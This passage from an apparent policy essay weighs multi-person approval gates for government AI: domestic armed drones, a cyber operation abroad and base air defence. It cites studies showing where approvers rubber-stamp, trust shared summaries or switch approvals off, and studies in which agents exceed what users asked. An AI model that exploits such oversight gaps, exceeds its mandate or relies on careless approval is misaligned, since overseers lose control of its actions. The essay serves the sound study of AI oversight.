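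Another way to replace the officers is to build AI systems that refuse as they did. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. They base it on the law of agency, which has always assumed that human agents must obey the law whatever their employers want. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, similarly compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

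An order's legality may be unclear when it is given. Yoon claimed to be using a power that the constitution gives the president, and the Constitutional Court did not rule against him until April 2025, four months later. Even then, judges disagreed about whether his subordinates had to obey him. When he told aides to prepare false guidance for the foreign press, the lower court thought they had to comply, but the appeals court decided they did not. Military lawyers such as Ryu did reach an answer within hours, so an AI system might too. But a government might treat a model that second-guesses its orders as defective, as the Pentagon more or less did with Claude.

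Copies of a model also vary less than officers do. One army corps stayed in its barracks while others moved because different people were making the decisions. If a single model ran every corps, they would probably all reach the same conclusion, and a training mistake or hidden change could make them all comply. This is the best reason to keep human approvers even if models learn to refuse. A flaw in the model would not directly affect the approvers' judgment, and if a leader packed the quorum with friends, the model could still refuse.

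### Which premises fail

The comparison assumes that the dangerous people rank below the approvers, so it fails outright when the danger is the head of state. Nuclear practice never put anyone above the American president, so it gives no support to a quorum meant to restrain a head of state. South Korea's Cabinet rule shows how little such a quorum restrains a leader who picks who attends. The comparison also assumes that other people will carry out the order. That assumption fails outright, at least for any force that has replaced its soldiers with AI, because the replacement is meant to remove those people.

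Designers can fix most of the other problems with the comparison. They can require several approvers only for a short list of physical acts, put the lock on the weapon rather than the model, have approvers set narrow limits on open-ended orders, and decide in advance what each system does if nobody responds to a request for approval. These measures don't work very well for surveillance or propaganda, where there may be nothing physical to lock, and they don't settle what loyal forces should do during a coup.

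Most of the premises that still hold with a new design matter for stopping a rogue officer, a thief or a mistake. The two that fail both concern misuse by the person at the top.

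## Requiring several approvers in three government uses of AI

Even when the list of grave acts is short and the lock is on the weapon, requiring several approvers works only as well as they read each request. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how people check an AI system's advice and requests. None tested officials in a real quorum, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what a government could expect.

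### How carefully people check

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Claude Code is a programming assistant that can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with it without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request changed to describe a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after answering 50 or more requests.

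Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace these requests with an automatic checker by default. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people guarding their own systems would probably do somewhat better. But the checker refused 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a person to it would have helped very little.

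Approvers do better when the screen shows them more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

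With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the improper requests. When the screen added the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. When it stated the combined effect of those steps, they approved 24.2%. The most effective screen also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and lowered approvals of proper requests from 92% to 86%. Only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be chance. Real approvers would also see improper requests much less than half the time, which makes it easier to approve by habit.

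A better display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's work on 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

Military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians of similar age and education seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly. Participants then saw advice, sometimes from an AI, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, when the AI disagreed with them, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice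 about 45% of the time. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, so growing familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference. But *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that experts lowered their standard of evidence as much as novices did when a screen showed them a recommendation.

These figures differ greatly from those in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, which describes a puzzle experiment where people who opened a chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. The tasks differed, and so did the order of events. Kahn and colleagues made everyone commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably made people more resistant to both bad and good advice.

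### Three approvers with one summary

A quorum of careless approvers can let through more dangerous requests than one of them would alone. If three people each refuse a dangerous request 13.6% of the time, independently, a two-of-three rule lets 95% of such requests through, compared with 86% for one person. Requiring all three to agree would still let 64% through. Majority voting improves on its members only when each of them is right more than half the time. If each person instead approves 24.2% of dangerous requests, the rate Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen, the two-of-three rule lets through about 15%.

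Those calculations assume that approvers err independently. If they all believe a shared summary that leaves out the problem in one of every ten improper requests, at least 10% of improper requests will be approved, however many people sign.

The closest test of this is a NASA-funded study from the late 1990s, which Skitka reports in *Automation*. In it, 48 pairs and 48 individuals flew a simple simulator. An automated aid gave six wrong instructions, though accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted each one. On average, participants followed more than three of the six, and pairs did no better than people alone. Telling participants they had to check the aid made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining the tendency to over-rely on automation reduced the average number followed from 3.8 to 2.6. The comparison with a quorum is loose,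 though, because only the pilot pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, and observed without having to approve the pilot's actions.

Relying on a shared source can also lead people to agree, and their agreement can be mistaken for confidence. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers scored a scientific paper based on the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

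Some evidence points the other way. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (2026), Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave logic puzzles to 22 individuals and six groups of four, each with a simulated AI that was wrong on six of 19 puzzles. The AI misled groups less than individuals, and it misled groups least when they talked before seeing its answer. Groups that talked first also rejected more of its correct answers and were slightly less accurate than groups that saw its answer first, though they had half as long to discuss that answer. Six groups are too few to settle much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that in a quiz competition, AI misled teams only 1.7% of the time when they had been right at first. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that AI help during cancer diagnosis made people's remaining errors about 45% less alike on its measure. This makes sense if the AI corrects mistakes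 that many people make, but it doesn't help when the AI itself is wrong, which is what a quorum exists to catch.

Each approver should record a judgment from the raw request before reading any summary, and then answer separately from the others. This will prevent some proper approvals, and how much that matters depends on the action. Three invented cases show the range of consequences.

### Armed drones inside the country

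A government owns several hundred armed drones that can patrol a city and fire without a pilot. After a week of riots in the capital, the head of state orders them into the streets.

If the order is wrongful, the drones could kill citizens or help the head of state seize power, and nobody could quickly undo either. A wrongful refusal usually does less harm because the police and the army can still respond, although people might die if gunmen were firing on a crowd and the drones were the nearest help. Moving the drones takes hours anyway, so the approvers have time to decide. They most need to guard against the head of state.

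A lock in each drone could block firing inside the country unless the drone has received the quorum's key. But if the lock relies on the drone's own location reading, whoever controls the drone might feed it a false position. It would be safer to keep the ammunition in a separate store that opens only with the quorum's key, much as Pakistan is thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles. This adds a delay that is acceptable inside the country but would not be on a battlefield.

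Five people might hold keys, with any three able to authorize an order. The head of state's appointees must be fewer than the quorum, in this case no more than two, so that every order needs the approval of at least one person he did not appoint. These outsiders might be the speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition and a senior judge. A plotter would arrest them first, as the list of names in Seoul showed, so silence has to count as refusal. Otherwise a leader could detain the approvers and announce that he could not reach them. Each outsider's institution should name a substitute in case of illness.

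The approvers need to see where the drones will go, how many, for how long, and when they may fire. They also need an account of the riots from someone who doesn't answer to the head of state, such as the city's mayor. People probably examine plans like this better than other kinds of requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The gap overstates the difference in care, because most single commands are harmless and some of the rejections surely reflect taste and not safety.

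The permission should expire after perhaps six hours, so that the leader would have to gather the votes to continue, rather than leaving opponents to gather the votes to stop, as Yoon's had to do to end martial law.

If the approvers can't be reached, the drones stay unarmed. Unarmed drones couldn't defend parliament against a renegade unit, so this default is acceptable only if the country keeps enough human soldiers to do so.

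### A cyber operation abroad

An intelligence agency tells an AI system to disable a hostile state's drone factory through its computers. The system finds a way in through the factory's software supplier, which also supplies several hospitals.

A wrongful step could shut down a hospital in a country that has no part in the dispute, or provoke retaliation. Missing the opportunity does less harm, because the factory keeps working for only a few more days, or its staff close the way in and the agency has to start again. The AI system might need only minutes for the whole operation, but the agency can usually wait hours before the steps that do damage. The main fear is that the system will do more than anyone intended, or that an eager commander will read too much into a broad instruction.

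One approval at the start would cover too much. One at the end would come too late, and people who oversaw agents through long tasks in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) also found a single confirmation at the end insufficient. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they can do and whether anyone can undo them. On that basis the agency could let the system look around the factory's network freely and require a quorum before it did any of the following:

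- entered a network that the instruction did not name
- altered or deleted anything
- released a program that could spread without further orders

The agency can enforce the approval requirement as long as the system's traffic leaves through servers it controls. Those servers can't stop a program already running inside the factory, so the program should wait for a signed signal before it does damage and erase itself if none arrives.

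For each of these steps, the approvers should see the original instruction word for word, the exact next step, and its combined effect with everything that came before. An update to the supplier's software looks harmless until someone notices that the hospitals install it too. Hossain and colleagues found that a one-sentence statement of the effect did not help when a breach ran through several intermediate steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the statement or the plain log. The monitoring software in the study caught 86% of breaches that depended on earlier steps when it had a full record of the agent's actions, but 64% when part of the record was missing. Refusing whatever it couldn't assess stopped many legitimate tasks. An intruder in a foreign network never has a full record, so the approvers' screen should also list missing information, such as who else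 uses the supplier.

Limits agreed beforehand can reduce the number of approval requests, but they have to include firm refusals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. Some participants judged each action as it came. Others first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The second group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. "Never touch a hospital's network" would be a better rule than "ask before touching a hospital's network",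 although an emergency would then need a slower procedure for changing the rule.

Two of three approvers would be enough here, provided they know different things. A lawyer, a commander and a technical specialist who did not plan the operation would be less likely to miss the same problem. If they don't answer, the system stops where it is and its permission lapses after a day or two. The agency could lose its access as a result, but waiting does little other harm.

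### Defending a base against incoming drones

Soldiers at a base abroad rely on an AI system that detects small attack drones and shoots them down. If the system detects a drone three kilometres away flying at 150 kilometres an hour, the drone reaches the base 72 seconds later. The volunteers took 33 seconds per target with the best screen. At that rate, an approver would need 22 minutes to check 40 drones arriving together. More approvers would not shorten this, since each has to check every target.

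Missing a real attack can kill soldiers within a minute or two, and a wrongful shot can bring down a friendly aircraft or an airliner. The danger comes mostly from error and enemy deception, not from disloyal officers. Having a person judge each shot would not necessarily be safer. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The cadets' reluctance to accept correct advice also suggests that human judgment may not be safer.

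Several officers can still approve the mission as a whole. Before the system is switched on, two of three officers would agree on what it may shoot at. The three might be the base commander, the air defence officer and the officer who coordinates with civilian air traffic. They might allow the system to engage only small, slow, uncrewed aircraft within three kilometres of the base and outside the airline routes. One officer on duty would decide whether to fire at anything larger, because larger aircraft are rarer and the system usually detects them from farther away. Before agreeing, the three officers would need to see the flight routes and the system's results in tests against aircraft that fly in the area. They can take days to decide, far longer than they would have during an attack.

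Any one officer should be able to stop the system, because an airliner may be seconds from danger. But that lets one frightened or disloyal officer disarm the base. The stop could last five minutes unless a second officer agrees to extend it.

If the approvers can't be reached when the permission runs out, the system should stay on. It could fall back to narrower limits and fire only at objects flying straight at the base. This is a form of pre-delegation, and the case for it is about the same as it was for the nuclear-armed air defence missiles of the 1950s, except that a mistake would do much less harm.

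If the officers had to renew the permission too often, they would pay less attention to each request. Renewing it every 12 hours, they would reach their fiftieth renewal in 25 days. Anthropic's testers answered their 50 requests in a single session, so the officers' attention might decline more slowly, but it would be wiser to ask for approval only when the limits change or once a month.

### Comparing the cases

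| Question | Armed drones at home | Cyber operation abroad | Defence of a base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful action | Dead citizens, possibly a coup | Harm to bystanders, retaliation | A friendly or civilian aircraft lost |
| Cost of a missed action | Some lives, if police and soldiers can't cope | A delay, or a lost way in | Soldiers killed within minutes |
| Time to decide | Hours | Hours before each damaging step | Seconds for a shot, days for the limits |
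| Main fear | The head of state | A system or commander that goes too far | Error and enemy deception |
| Place of the gate | The ammunition store | The agency's servers, and a signal to release damage | The switch and the limits on firing |
| What approvers see | Place, number, duration, firing rules, an outside report | Instruction, next step, combined effect, gaps in knowledge | Limits, flight routes, test record |
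| Approvers | Three of five, at most two chosen by the leader | Two of three, with different expertise | Two of three officers |
| If nobody answers | Drones stay unarmed | The system stops and its permission lapses | Defence continues within narrower limits |

The cyber operation is the easiest place to start, because delay does little harm and the agency already controls the path its system uses. The domestic drones most need a quorum, but theirs is also the hardest to design, because it is meant to restrain the person giving the order. For the base, a second officer mainly helps to catch a badly drawn limit, and better tests of the system would probably save more lives.

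### Testing a gate before relying on it

The nuclear record suggests four things to check. One is whether operators can approve actions in advance, as the Air Force in effect did when it set its code to zeros. Programmers who use AI agents often do this. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request for approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

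An inspector could count how many grave actions went ahead under a standing permission, and could try to carry one out without the approvers. The base relies on a standing permission by design, so there the inspector would check whether its limits had widened since the officers agreed to them.

Regular exercises matter too, but Strategic Command's reliability tests cover only valid orders. A gate's approvers should also receive improper requests that look real, as Anthropic's testers did, while the system ensures that approving one has no effect. If a quorum refuses 59 such requests in a row, an inspector can be 95% confident that it lets through fewer than one in 20, because a quorum that missed one in 20 would do this only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). At three tests a month, this would take 20 months. Approvers who know that tests are frequent will pay more attention, so the results will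 overstate their usual reliability. The same exercises can measure how long it takes to gather a quorum at three in the morning.

It is harder to test whether the approvers are independent. Separate offices and passwords don't show that they are, as the four groups that missed the warheads at Minot demonstrated. One sign is how often the approvers disagree on difficult requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had reviewers label 125 actions of AI agents as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Approvers who have never split on a hard request may be sharing a summary or waiting for their senior member to answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking people for reasons when they agree with a recommendation as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.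 Approvers will object to the paperwork, which may not be worth much for the base's monthly permission but takes almost no time for a handful of domestic deployments a year.

The last thing to check is whether the gate binds the leader. An inspector can learn most of this from the rules, including whether the leader can appoint a majority of the quorum, dismiss a member who refuses, or order an administrator to change the list of approvers. A change to that list could require the existing approvers' consent and take effect only after a month, so that nobody could rush it through during a crisis. An exercise could also include an improper order that appears to come from the leader's office, but no exercise can show how the approvers would behave with soldiers outside the door. This check hardly matters for the base, and it matters for the cyber operation only if the leader wants to start a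 war by stealth. It matters more for armed drones inside the country, because a gate that fails it would stop a rogue general but not the head of state.
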